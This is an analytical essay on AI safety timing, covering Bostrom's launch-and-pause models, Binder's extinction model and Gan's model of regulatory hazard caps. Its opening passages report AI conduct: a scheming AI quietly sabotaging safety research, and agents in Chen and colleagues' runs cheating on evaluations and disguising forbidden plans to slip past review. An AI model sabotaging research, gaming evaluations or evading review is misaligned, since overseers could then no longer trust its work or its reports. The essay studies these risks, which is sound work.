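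If compute is the bottleneck, AI could speed up safety research more than capability research, provided that small experiments are enough to answer the important safety questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most where pure reasoning or simulation is enough, and least where experiments are slow or expensive. A mathematical argument about alignment needs few chips, and so does a half-hour training run on a small model, while testing a new way to train the largest models can take far more.

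AI systems that do research are also easier to monitor than people in some ways. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive records of their work, and that companies can monitor them continuously, which few human employees would accept. But people usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to get the right answer, and this is harder to know about an AI.

A scheming AI could do excellent capability research while deliberately spoiling safety research or holding back its best ideas for it. Carlsmith calls this differential sabotage. It would lower s without lowering c, and someone who measured only the pace of AI progress would see nothing wrong. Carlsmith finds the prospect of relying on research from a scheming AI "quite scary," but he thinks scheming might not arise in the AI that developers want to use, or that they might be able to detect and prevent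 it.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 agent runs. Most of those agents had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past review. The agents made little effort to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that cared more about its score could tamper with the evaluation itself.

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get trustworthy work from AI on questions that people judge badly. Developers could train AI on similar questions that are easier to check, but they would struggle to confirm that the skill had carried over. They could also break a hard judgment into smaller ones, but some of those would still be hard, and someone would have to combine the answers correctly. Another idea is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that capture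 the findings, so people have less to check.

People would still need time to do the checking. If it takes them a month to review the safety evidence for each new generation of AI, they can review three generations in a three-month interval, however many years' worth of research the AI systems have done.

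## How long a pause after AGI would be worth taking

A pause after AGI would give people the months they may need to check each new system, but some people would die during it who might have lived much longer if superintelligence had come sooner and gone well. In February 2026 Bostrom tried to work out how long a pause would be worth taking for people now alive, given those deaths. Under most of his assumptions the answer is a few years at most, and often only months. It depends on how fast safety research progresses, and even more on whose lives count.

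### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the problem is a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if a launch goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, he assumes everyone dies immediately.

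Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97 percent. The result depends on the size of the prize. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest risk worth taking would be 33 percent.

This comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer, so Bostrom's next model adds it.

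### The best time to launch

The timing model needs six quantities:

- **t** is the number of years until launch.
- **p0** is the chance of catastrophe if developers launch now.
- **g** is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes.
- **r** is the same rate in continuous form, r = −ln(1 − g), where ln is the natural logarithm.
- **m0** is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40.
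- **m1** is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

After t years of safety work, the risk at launch is p = p0·e^(−rt). The share of today's people still alive by then is e^(−m0·t). The average number of years they can expect is therefore

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p) × 1/m1

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

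Now suppose developers wait slightly longer. For each extra year of waiting, the risk falls at the rate r·p, which is worth r·p/m1 years of life to each person still alive. Each of them also gets a year of ordinary life. But people die at the rate m0, and each of those who die loses a (1 − p) chance of 1/m1 more years. At the best launch time the gain equals the loss:

r·p/m1 + 1 = m0(1 − p)/m1

Solving for p gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

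p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If the risk is already at or below p*, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise developers should wait until p0·e^(−rt) has fallen to p*, which takes

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

A negative answer means no wait. The table works this out for a launch that would carry a 50 percent risk today.

| Remaining risk removed per year | r | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
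|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 69% | none |
| 7.5% | 0.078 | 24% | 9.6 years |
| 20% | 0.223 | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
| 90% | 2.303 | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

In the 20 percent row, launching today would give people 700 more years on average, because they would have a 50 percent chance of gaining 1,400 years and would otherwise gain none. Waiting 7.3 years would raise the average to about 1,060. Waiting 20 years would cut the risk to 0.6 percent, but the average would fall to about 860, because 39 percent of today's people would have died before the launch.

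Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If research removes 1 percent of the risk per year, the first year of waiting lowers it only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die. If research removes 90 percent per year, the risk falls to 5 percent after one year and 0.5 percent after two, so further waiting soon gains little. The longest wait, 9.6 years, comes when research removes about 7.5 percent of the risk per year.

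A developer who learns that safety research has stalled may have a reason to launch sooner, even though the system is no safer than before. Similarly, a patient has less reason to postpone surgery if the surgeon isn't getting any better. This reasoning is hard to accept when a launch could kill everyone, and most of the objections to Bostrom's paper are about how he values that outcome.

The best wait also depends on the starting risk. If research removes 10 percent of the risk per year, the best wait is zero at a starting risk of 5 percent, 8 months at 20 percent, and almost 14 years at 80 percent. One reader of Bostrom's paper found that its table wrongly lists a wait of 14.3 years, instead of 31.4, for the case where the starting risk is 95 percent and research removes 1 percent of the risk per year.

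Some readers objected that the 1,400-year figure is arbitrary, and one thought that a life expectancy of a million years would make immediate launch the best choice in the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily. But under the formula, a larger number would hardly change the result. If people never died after a successful launch, m1 would be zero, and the best wait would fall only from 7.3 years to 7.2. A longer life after launch makes it more important to live until the launch, but also more important that the launch succeeds. A much smaller gain would change the wait more, to 12 years if success added only 20 years of life.

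### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adds a discount rate of 3 percent a year, so a year of life counts for less the further off it is. At that rate, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and a 40-year life about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary life, rather than 35 times as much, so people have less reason to gamble on it.

He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes the gamble more attractive again. Last, he adds risk aversion, because few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left. With a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics, a person would need about a 60 percent chance of winning to accept that bet.

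The table shows the effect of adding these assumptions one after another. The waits are Bostrom's, and the figures in the second column follow from his assumptions.

| Version of the model | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Wait at 50% risk, with 10% removed per year | Wait at 50% risk, with 1% removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | none |
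| With discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | none |
| And risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

When safety research is fast, these assumptions make little difference. If it removes half the risk each year, all four versions give a wait of between 3.2 and 3.9 years. When research is slow, the wait can range from nothing to a generation, depending on the assumptions. Discounting favors a later launch if life afterward is only longer, but an earlier one if life afterward is so much better that impatient people don't want to wait for it.

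Even when the model includes risk aversion, the best launch date can carry a high risk of catastrophe. If that risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it is still 21 percent at the best launch date.

### Hurrying to AGI and pausing there

Bostrom expects a safety windfall, a period of rapid progress in safety research, once AGI exists. In his two-phase model, the rate of safety progress is high for the first 3.6 months after AGI, lower for the next year, and much lower after that (phases 2a to 2d). The model keeps the earlier assumptions about discounting, better lives and risk aversion. The next table gives the best length of pause after AGI if safety research removes 5 percent of the risk per year before AGI.

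| Time until AGI | 5% risk if launched today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few pause lengths recur because they are the times when the phases end. In the simple formula, waiting is worthwhile while the risk is above about 8 percent if research removes 25 percent of the risk per year, but the threshold rises to about 32 percent if research removes only 5 percent per year. A system that starts at 50 percent risk is at 26 percent when the rate drops, 1.3 years after AGI. That is between the two thresholds, so waiting is worthwhile until then but not afterward.

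Bostrom's finding that short pauses are usually best depends largely on his assumption that safety research progresses fast for only a short time. If research kept removing 25 percent of the risk per year for three years instead of one, the best pause at 50 percent risk would be 3.3 years. A developer probably couldn't know in advance how long the fast phase would last. A sensible rule would be to keep pausing as long as the research is going well, rather than fix the length beforehand.

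Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the time until AGI, which often leads to a launch before AGI would otherwise have existed. Suppose AGI is 20 years away, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and research removes 5 percent of that risk per year until AGI. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately instead of waiting 20 years, then pause for 1.3 years. The comparison below applies his rates to both plans.

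| | AGI in 20 years, then an 11-month pause | AGI now, then a 1.3-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive who die before launch | 41% | 3% |
| Risk at launch | 10% | 26% |
| Chance that a person now alive lives to see a successful launch | 53% | 72% |

Reaching AGI quickly is better because safety research goes much faster with a real AGI available, and because fewer people die of other causes in the meantime. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers would reach AGI quickly and then move slowly toward superintelligence.

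Nearly all the benefit comes from the pause. If developers launched as soon as they had AGI, a person now alive would have about a 50 percent chance of seeing a successful launch, whether or not the developers had hurried to get there. But the risk at launch would be 50 percent if they had hurried and 18 percent if they had not. Hurrying is therefore a bad bet for anyone who doubts that the pause will happen. Bostrom notes that the front-runner's lead is only a small number of months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably outlast it.

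The model also assumes that skipping 20 years makes AGI more dangerous only because developers miss safety research, but governments would miss those years too. The plan works less well when the danger is very high. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80 percent, Bostrom finds no benefit in launching earlier than in the version of the model where nobody can speed up development.

### Letting tests decide

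Unlike all these models, Bostrom's last version does not assume that the developer knows how dangerous the system is. When AGI arrives, its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. The developer learns more about the risk from periodic safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its risk at the time.

The average of the seven values is 50 percent, so by the first test, about ten weeks after AGI, research alone has lowered the developer's estimate to 40 percent. Passing the test lowers the estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. No single launch date suits both cases, so the developer needs a policy, meaning a rule for whether to launch or keep working given the results so far.

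Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backward from the end of the period, comparing at each step the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence. If AGI exists today and research slows to 5 percent a year after the windfall, the best policy delays launch by an average of 1.4 years for a system whose true initial risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years for one at 50 percent, and 8.9 years for one at 99 percent. A developer who knew the initial risk was 1 percent would launch immediately, so the 1.4-year delay results from uncertainty about the risk.

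Testing does not always mean more waiting, or even less risk. Compared with the best fixed pause under the same uncertainty, it has these effects in three of his scenarios:

| Scenario | Average wait without tests | With tests | Average risk at launch without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, later progress 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| AGI now, later progress 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
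| AGI in 5 years, progress before and later 10% a year | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

In the middle row, tests let the developer launch apparently safe systems two years sooner on average, with slightly more risk. People now alive still benefit by the model's measure, but testing adds only 0.06 to 3.6 percent across the eight scenarios, because the tests are infrequent and crude. Bostrom says they can separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones, but usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

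Better tests would be worth more, especially if they also showed researchers what to fix. But a test is useful only if a bad result can stop the launch. In the model, the developer is willing to wait another five years after a run of failures, but a company with rivals may not be.

### People now alive and everyone after them

In Bostrom's model, hurrying to AGI raises a living person's chance of seeing a successful launch from 53 percent to 72 percent, but it also raises the chance that the launch kills everyone from 10 percent to 26 percent. Bostrom can recommend hurrying because he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts the people who could live later. None of them would ever live if humanity died out, whereas they would lose very little from a 20-year delay.

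A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites as earlier work, shows how much this matters. Binder asks when to launch in order to give humanity the best chance of surviving. The cost of waiting is no longer that individuals die but that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might wipe out the species first. Let d be the yearly rate of extinction from such causes, and suppose that a successful launch ends the danger. The chance that humanity comes through is then

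S(t) = e^(−d·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

It is highest when the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportion to its current level, exactly as fast as other dangers threaten extinction. Solving for the risk at that point gives

p* = d/(d + r)

Binder's rule is Bostrom's stopping rule with the extinction rate in place of the individual death rate, and with no deaths after a successful launch. Individuals die at about 2.5 percent a year, while Binder's illustrative extinction rate is 0.1 percent a year. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, launch should come once the risk falls to 19 percent under Bostrom's rule, and below 1 percent under Binder's. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the wait is 9 years under Bostrom's rule and 38 under Binder's.

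The gap is even wider with Bostrom's own phases, because safety progress after the windfall is so slow. If AGI exists today and carries a 50 percent risk, the best pause for people now alive is 1.3 years, while the pause that gives humanity the best chance is about 78 years. Both figures assume the same safety research with the same results.

Nobody knows the true extinction rate from other dangers, but the best wait varies much less than the rate does. With steady progress of 10 percent a year, lowering the rate a hundredfold, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, lengthens the wait from 17 years to 59. The rate could rise after AGI, which would shorten the wait. In Binder's model, waiting forever is never the best choice. Unless the other dangers fade away, they will eventually destroy humanity, so at some point even a risky launch is better than waiting longer.

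Binder also noticed that a government that fears destruction in a war may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 percent, it would launch superintelligence once the risk of doing so fell to about 9 percent, long before Binder's rule for humanity would allow it. Safety research that cuts the risk from 12 percent to 5 percent could then lead such a government to launch immediately, even though humanity would be better off if everyone waited.

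Readers criticized Bostrom's paper most for adopting the view that only living people count. One argued that, by the same analysis, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another pointed out that a patient who chooses risky surgery endangers only their own life. Others said that even if only living people count, many of them want their children to have a future and humanity to go on, and the model gives those wishes no weight.

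Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it worth studying separately because ethics is complicated. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He noted that people love their parents as well as their children, and that parents generally benefit from an earlier launch.

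One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. That seems right, and even a modest concern for the future changes the results a great deal. Another reader reran the simple timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent of the remaining risk removed each year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from 19 percent to 6 percent. Every wait in the table grew by at least four years.

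A tenth is a lot in this example, about 112 years per person. But people would be giving up part of a gain they do not yet have, and would still expect about 1,000 years. It is unclear whether they would agree to this. One of Bostrom's defenders pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when the question was put in the plainest way.

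Bostrom also planned to analyze the timing from an impersonal view, but left that for future work. In 2003 he argued that, on such a view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. "A few years at most" therefore answers a narrower question than governments face.

### Killing 97 percent for certain

According to a footnote in Bostrom's paper, the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader applied this to the choice between launching now and never launching. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies would count the same as a plan that certainly kills 97 percent of people and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. If the plan killed slightly less than 97 percent, the calculation would favor it over never launching, although almost everyone would find it monstrous.

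The reader then argued that the gamble is even worse than the plan. Under the plan, 3 percent of people, about 240 million, are certain to survive and can have children and rebuild. The gamble has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. So anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the mass killing to the gamble, and anyone who rejects the killing should reject the gamble too.

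Bostrom answered that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. It leaves out much that matters, including risk aversion and how the benefits are shared. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected numbers are the same. Some egalitarians would also object that the lottery gives people extremely unequal lives, even though their chances are equal.

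These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. Accounting for discounting, better lives and risk aversion lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 percent to 61 percent, but a plan to kill 61 percent of humanity would still horrify people. Waiting for safety research helps more, though the reader noted that the risk can still be high after the wait. If launching today would carry a 50 percent risk and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under the simple timing model is after about nine years, when the risk is 32 percent. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting a technology develop may also do less to defend a company that decides to launch, since the company would be imposing the risk on everyone else.

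Other readers doubted that a long life and a quick death were the only possible outcomes. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than dying. Bostrom's models have no outcome worse than death, and adding one would make waiting more attractive if safety research also made it less likely.

The models also assume that everyone benefits from a successful launch. If only 3,000 billionaires received the 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by a few hours, and launching would be worthwhile for people in general only if the risk were close to zero.

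## Risk while waiting, and what can be promised when the safety yield is unknown

In Bostrom's timing models, AI can cause a catastrophe only when developers launch it, so the people who die during a pause die of ordinary causes. But companies would probably keep using their AGI while they waited, and it might cause a catastrophe before anyone built a successor. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models this danger and examines what a regulator could promise about both risk and delay without knowing how much protection a month of safety research provides.

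### Two kinds of hazard

State hazard builds up while a system is in use, because each month gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long the advance takes.

Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless safety research makes progress in the meantime. Suppose developers take four steps to get from AGI to superintelligence, and each step adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. Between steps, the system they are running adds 0.01 a month. If they wait three months before each step, state hazard is 0.12 and step hazard is 0.20, for a total of 0.32, or a 27 percent chance of catastrophe. If they wait six months, state hazard doubles to 0.24, the total rises to 0.44, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 36 percent.

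Now suppose that each month of safety research also removes part of all the hazard that remains, of both kinds.

| Remaining hazard removed per month | Risk with three months before each step | Risk with six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 36% |
| 5% | 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 15% | 13% |

With these invented numbers, going at half speed is safer only if research removes at least about 6 percent of the hazard each month. Below that rate, researchers still learn something, but not enough to make up for the longer exposure.

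Bostrom distinguished state hazards from step hazards in his 2014 book. According to *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group's notes on the book, he judged the state hazard of the world before AI to be low compared with the step hazard of creating superintelligence. That favors patience before AGI. After AGI, the state hazard includes whatever the AGI itself might do, so waiting could be more dangerous.

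### Whether going faster is safer

The same distinction can also support speeding up. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies it to technology as a whole. If the hazard depends only on which technologies exist, doubling the speed of progress halves the time people spend at each level of technology and therefore halves the danger they face there. If progress stopped, even a small constant hazard would add up without limit and eventually be fatal.

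They call step hazard "transition risk" and let it grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The danger of covering a given stretch of progress is then proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because going twice as fast doubles the hazard per month and halves the number of months. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. ζ could be that high if experiments are riskier when many run at once.

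The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025, updated January 2026) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high, partly because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage on the trade-off between state risk and transition risk. According to the passage, if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, there may be a limit to how fast it is safe to go, but some growth is still safer than none as long as there is any state risk. 2PM takes the paper to mean that pausing only lengthens people's exposure to danger.

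That conclusion does not carry over to a pause in AI development during which safety research continues. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, safety depends on the level of technology, so people gain nothing by spending longer at one level. They also give an example in which safety tools improve over time, however fast other technology advances, and speeding up can turn a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. A pause with continuing safety research is much closer to this example, so whether it helps depends on the safety yield.

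### How Gan's model works

Gan follows AI from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The leading developer has an amount of compute, K, that keeps growing. It gives a share x to capability research and a share s to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Three equations describe what follows:

speed of capability gain = φ(F) × √(xK)

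monthly growth of safety knowledge = σ × y(s)

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability gain] × e^(−S)

In the equation for capability, φ(F) is how productive research is when a model of capability F helps with it. In the scenario below, φ rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

In the equation for safety knowledge, σ is the safety yield when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The multiplier y(s) is 1 at that share and only 2.74 if all compute goes to safety.

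The hazard equation puts the state hazard h(F) and the step hazard in the same brackets, so accumulated safety knowledge, S, shrinks both in the same proportion. Each 0.69 added to S halves them.

A regulator in this model wants to promise that the monthly hazard will not exceed a cap, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12-month limit stands for the lead over a rival. A developer that falls 15 months behind the full-speed schedule and then catches up still breaks the second promise, since a rival could have overtaken it in between.

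The regulator has to choose the rules before learning the safety yield σ. Gan therefore counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every yield the regulator cannot rule out.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Gan takes the scenario's main figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project published in August 2026. It supposed, "for the sake of example," that the period would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimated that independent assessors could lower that chance to about 40 percent by limiting each company's risk, while the United States stayed ahead of China.

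At full speed, the hazard in Gan's scenario rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. A month at 1.20 would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest.

To get a safety yield from these figures, Gan treats the assessors' limits as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share, and afterward development follows the same path as before. The calculation has four steps:

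1. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.511.
2. The first model is not very dangerous, so waiting a year with it adds only 0.018.
3. The year of research must therefore cut the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which is 36 percent of what it was.
4. Removing 8.3 percent a month for 12 months does this.

Gan calculated the yield of 8.3 percent a month from the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent, and nobody has measured whether that yield, or the assumptions behind it, are right. The scenario is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, because Gan assumed that result to find the yield. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent, the same calculation would have given a yield of 3.6 percent a month.

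### The lowest yield that allows both promises

The scenario's hazard cap is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. The AI Futures Project had suggested 1 percent each as an example. At full speed, the companies would exceed Gan's cap from the start of the fourteenth month.

The last model is the hardest to keep under the cap. Without any safety knowledge, it would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Researchers therefore need enough knowledge to cut the hazard 57-fold:

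S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) = 4.05

The fastest they can learn, with all compute on safety, is the fitted yield of 0.0861 a month (8.3 percent in continuous form) times 2.74, or 0.236 a month. The time they need is at least

T ≥ 4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months

The period can last up to 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay, which is enough at the fitted yield, where the minimum time is 17.2 months. The minimum time is inversely proportional to the yield, so it reaches 30 months when the yield is 17.2/30 = 0.57 of the fitted value, or about 4.8 percent a month. Below that yield, no rule for dividing the compute or arranging the pauses can meet both promises.

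A regulator who thinks the yield might be only half the fitted value must either allow at least 34.4 months to keep the same cap or raise the cap to at least 0.082 a month to keep the 30-month limit. If the yield could be close to zero, the regulator can't safely promise any cap below the last model's unprotected hazard.

This result depends heavily on the guess of 40 percent. A guess of 60 percent implies a yield of 3.6 percent. With that yield, and the rest of the scenario refitted to match, the minimum time under the same cap would be 31.5 months, and neither promise could be kept even if the fitted yield were exactly right.

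The bound also favors the regulator because it assumes that safety research can use all the compute for 30 months while capability still reaches its endpoint. Reaching that endpoint would take compute too, so a real policy needs a higher safety yield than the bound.

### Learning first and building later

Gan therefore looks for a policy that works, and calls it learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and holds capability constant. It then follows the full-speed path with a delay of exactly one year.

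Compute growth makes this easier than it sounds. In the scenario, compute doubles every six months, so the developer has four times as much after a year. It can then repeat the original capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety.

This policy keeps both promises if the yield is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that yield, the year of waiting adds 1.96 units of safety knowledge and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 is 0.69 units above the 4.05 in the lower bound, because a developer moving at full pace also faces step hazard, which doubles the danger of the last model. If the yield is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, nobody knows whether any policy can keep both promises.

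The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent if the yield is 0.69 of the fitted value, and 2 percent if it equals the fitted value. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so over two years they lose the entire value of AI services. Gan puts their loss over five years at 13 percent of that value, which is that low only because services become much more valuable later.

If the regulator can be sure that the yield is at least the fitted value, a much milder version is enough. The developer learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers lose about 4 percent of the five-year value and about half of the two-year value. The risk is 8 percent, which leaves no margin under the cap. Better evidence about the yield would therefore greatly benefit customers, even if the yield itself stayed the same.

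Gan may make learning first look better than it is by assuming that compute grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. A company that served no customers for 30 months might struggle to pay for 32 times as many chips. If its compute did not grow during the first year, the company would need half of its compute for capability research afterward, and by Gan's formulas the required yield would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78 of the fitted value.

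The policy also depends on early knowledge still protecting much stronger models. If half of that knowledge no longer applies by the end of the period, learning first needs a yield 1.07 times the fitted value, so it would fail even if the fitted value were correct.

### Why a monthly cap promises less than it seems to

A hazard cap of 0.0492 a month for 30 months allows a cumulative hazard of 1.48, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, which is slightly worse than the 75 percent risk at full speed. The actual risk under the cap depends on how developers comply with it.

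Developers could instead go at full speed until the hazard reaches the cap, then slow down just enough to stay there and move the freed compute into safety research. At the fitted yield, this also uses exactly 12 months of delay, but the risk of catastrophe is 64.5 percent. Learning first stays within the same cap and delay limit with a risk of 2 percent. Developers who slow down only when they reach the cap spend the whole extra year close to it, with very dangerous models.

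The alternative is to regulate how companies use their compute. A rule that fixes these shares settles the development dates in advance and lets the risk vary with the yield, while a cap fixes the hazard and lets the delay vary. Gan compares several of the rules that the AI Futures Project proposed:

- **Compute shares** set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research.
- **A pause with safety research** moves the compute used for capability research into safety for 12 months.
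- **A hazard cap** has developers slow down only when they reach it.
- **A lag** allows companies to do AI research only with models from some months earlier.

The table gives the risk of catastrophe under each rule. Gan adjusts every rule to use 12 months of delay and adjusts the hazards so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Rule | Fitted yield | Half the fitted yield | A quarter of it |
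|---|---|---|---|
| Compute shares | 16% | 40% | 60% |
| Pause with safety research | 20% | 40% | 54% |
| Hazard cap | 65% | 96% | 99% or more |
| Lag | 68% | 81% | 87% |

The cap and the lag do badly when research is weak because they add most of their delay late, when state hazard is high. This result assumes one way of complying with the cap, and a regulator could instead require developers to learn first. It also assumes that the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent. If instead the danger before any safety research is held fixed, halving the research yield raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent. Keeping the original cap then lowers the risk to 88 percent but requires almost 33 months of delay.

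### Waiting early or late

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in the process. Going too fast is more dangerous then, and smarter AI can get more done in each extra month. Gan's scenario points toward waiting early. For a short pause, the hazard that each month saves is

yield × hazard still ahead − hazard of the current model

This resembles Bostrom's timing rule, with danger from the AGI itself in place of ordinary deaths. At the start of the scenario, a month of research at the usual share reduces cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. This reduction shrinks as capability grows, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good. By then the current model is very dangerous, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to prevent.

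Gan also tests the idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. If the yield triples over the period, an immediate 12-month pause is still best. If half of early knowledge also stops applying, the best start is just after month nine, but waiting until then only reduces the remaining risk from 30 percent to 27 percent. A late pause also has to begin before the hazard exceeds the cap. In this version of the scenario, no start date satisfies the original cap.

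Gan assumes, however, that a paused model still poses its full state hazard, except for what safety research removes. The AI Futures Project proposes that a company that catches its model misbehaving should stop using the model until the company has a remedy. That could remove much of the state hazard and make a late pause far more attractive than it looks in Gan's scenario. Researchers would still need to run the model to study it, but they could do so under much tighter control.

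Waiting can reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points with a yield of zero. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later passes through the most dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time exposed to their state hazard. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead. The benefit of the early pause assumes that step hazard does not depend on speed. If ζ is well above 1, the faster progress after the pause could be more dangerous than the original path.

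### What the model leaves out

In Gan's model, the rival does not respond to what the leading companies do. The 12-month limit is fixed, and comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up if the United States stopped. A rival that sped up, or that slowed down in return, would change how much delay the regulator could allow. Gan also assumes that companies follow the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. A cap of 1.6 percent a month would be hard to enforce if two competent assessors could estimate the same company's hazard at 0.5 percent and 5 percent.

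Gan's main scenario assumes that people will still control top-expert-dominating AI when it arrives and can use it to align its successors, so the danger ends there. This leaves out the risk of going from that AI to superintelligence, which is the most important risk for anyone who thinks that step is the most dangerous. Gan also considers a version in which state hazard continues after the endpoint and fades as research goes on. Late delay is more valuable in that version because the extra knowledge protects people for longer. The hazard cap lowers the risk by 52 percentage points, compared with about 10 in the main scenario.

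If the period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the required yields change only modestly. Gan refits the scenario and gets a slightly lower yield and a tighter cap of 0.0358 a month. Developers then have 48 months to learn. The lowest yield that allows both promises falls from 0.57 of the fitted value to 0.50, and the lowest yield for learning first falls from 0.69 to 0.59. The loss to customers rises steeply, though. If all the spare compute goes to safety, they wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

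Many people think a starting risk of 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group that gave 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. When Gan reruns the scenario with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the required yields remain 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value. But this is because the cap shrinks with the risk, to 0.0102 a month for a starting risk of 25 percent and 0.0018 for 5 percent.

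A regulator might instead keep the cap at 0.0492 whatever the starting risk. If the starting risk were 25 percent, then by the same formula the last model would need only a 12-fold cut in hazard, and the lowest yield that allowed both promises would be 0.35 of the fitted value. If the starting risk were 5 percent, that yield would be 0.11 of the fitted value. Whether the two promises are compatible therefore depends on how dangerous the last model would be without safety research and on how productive that research is.

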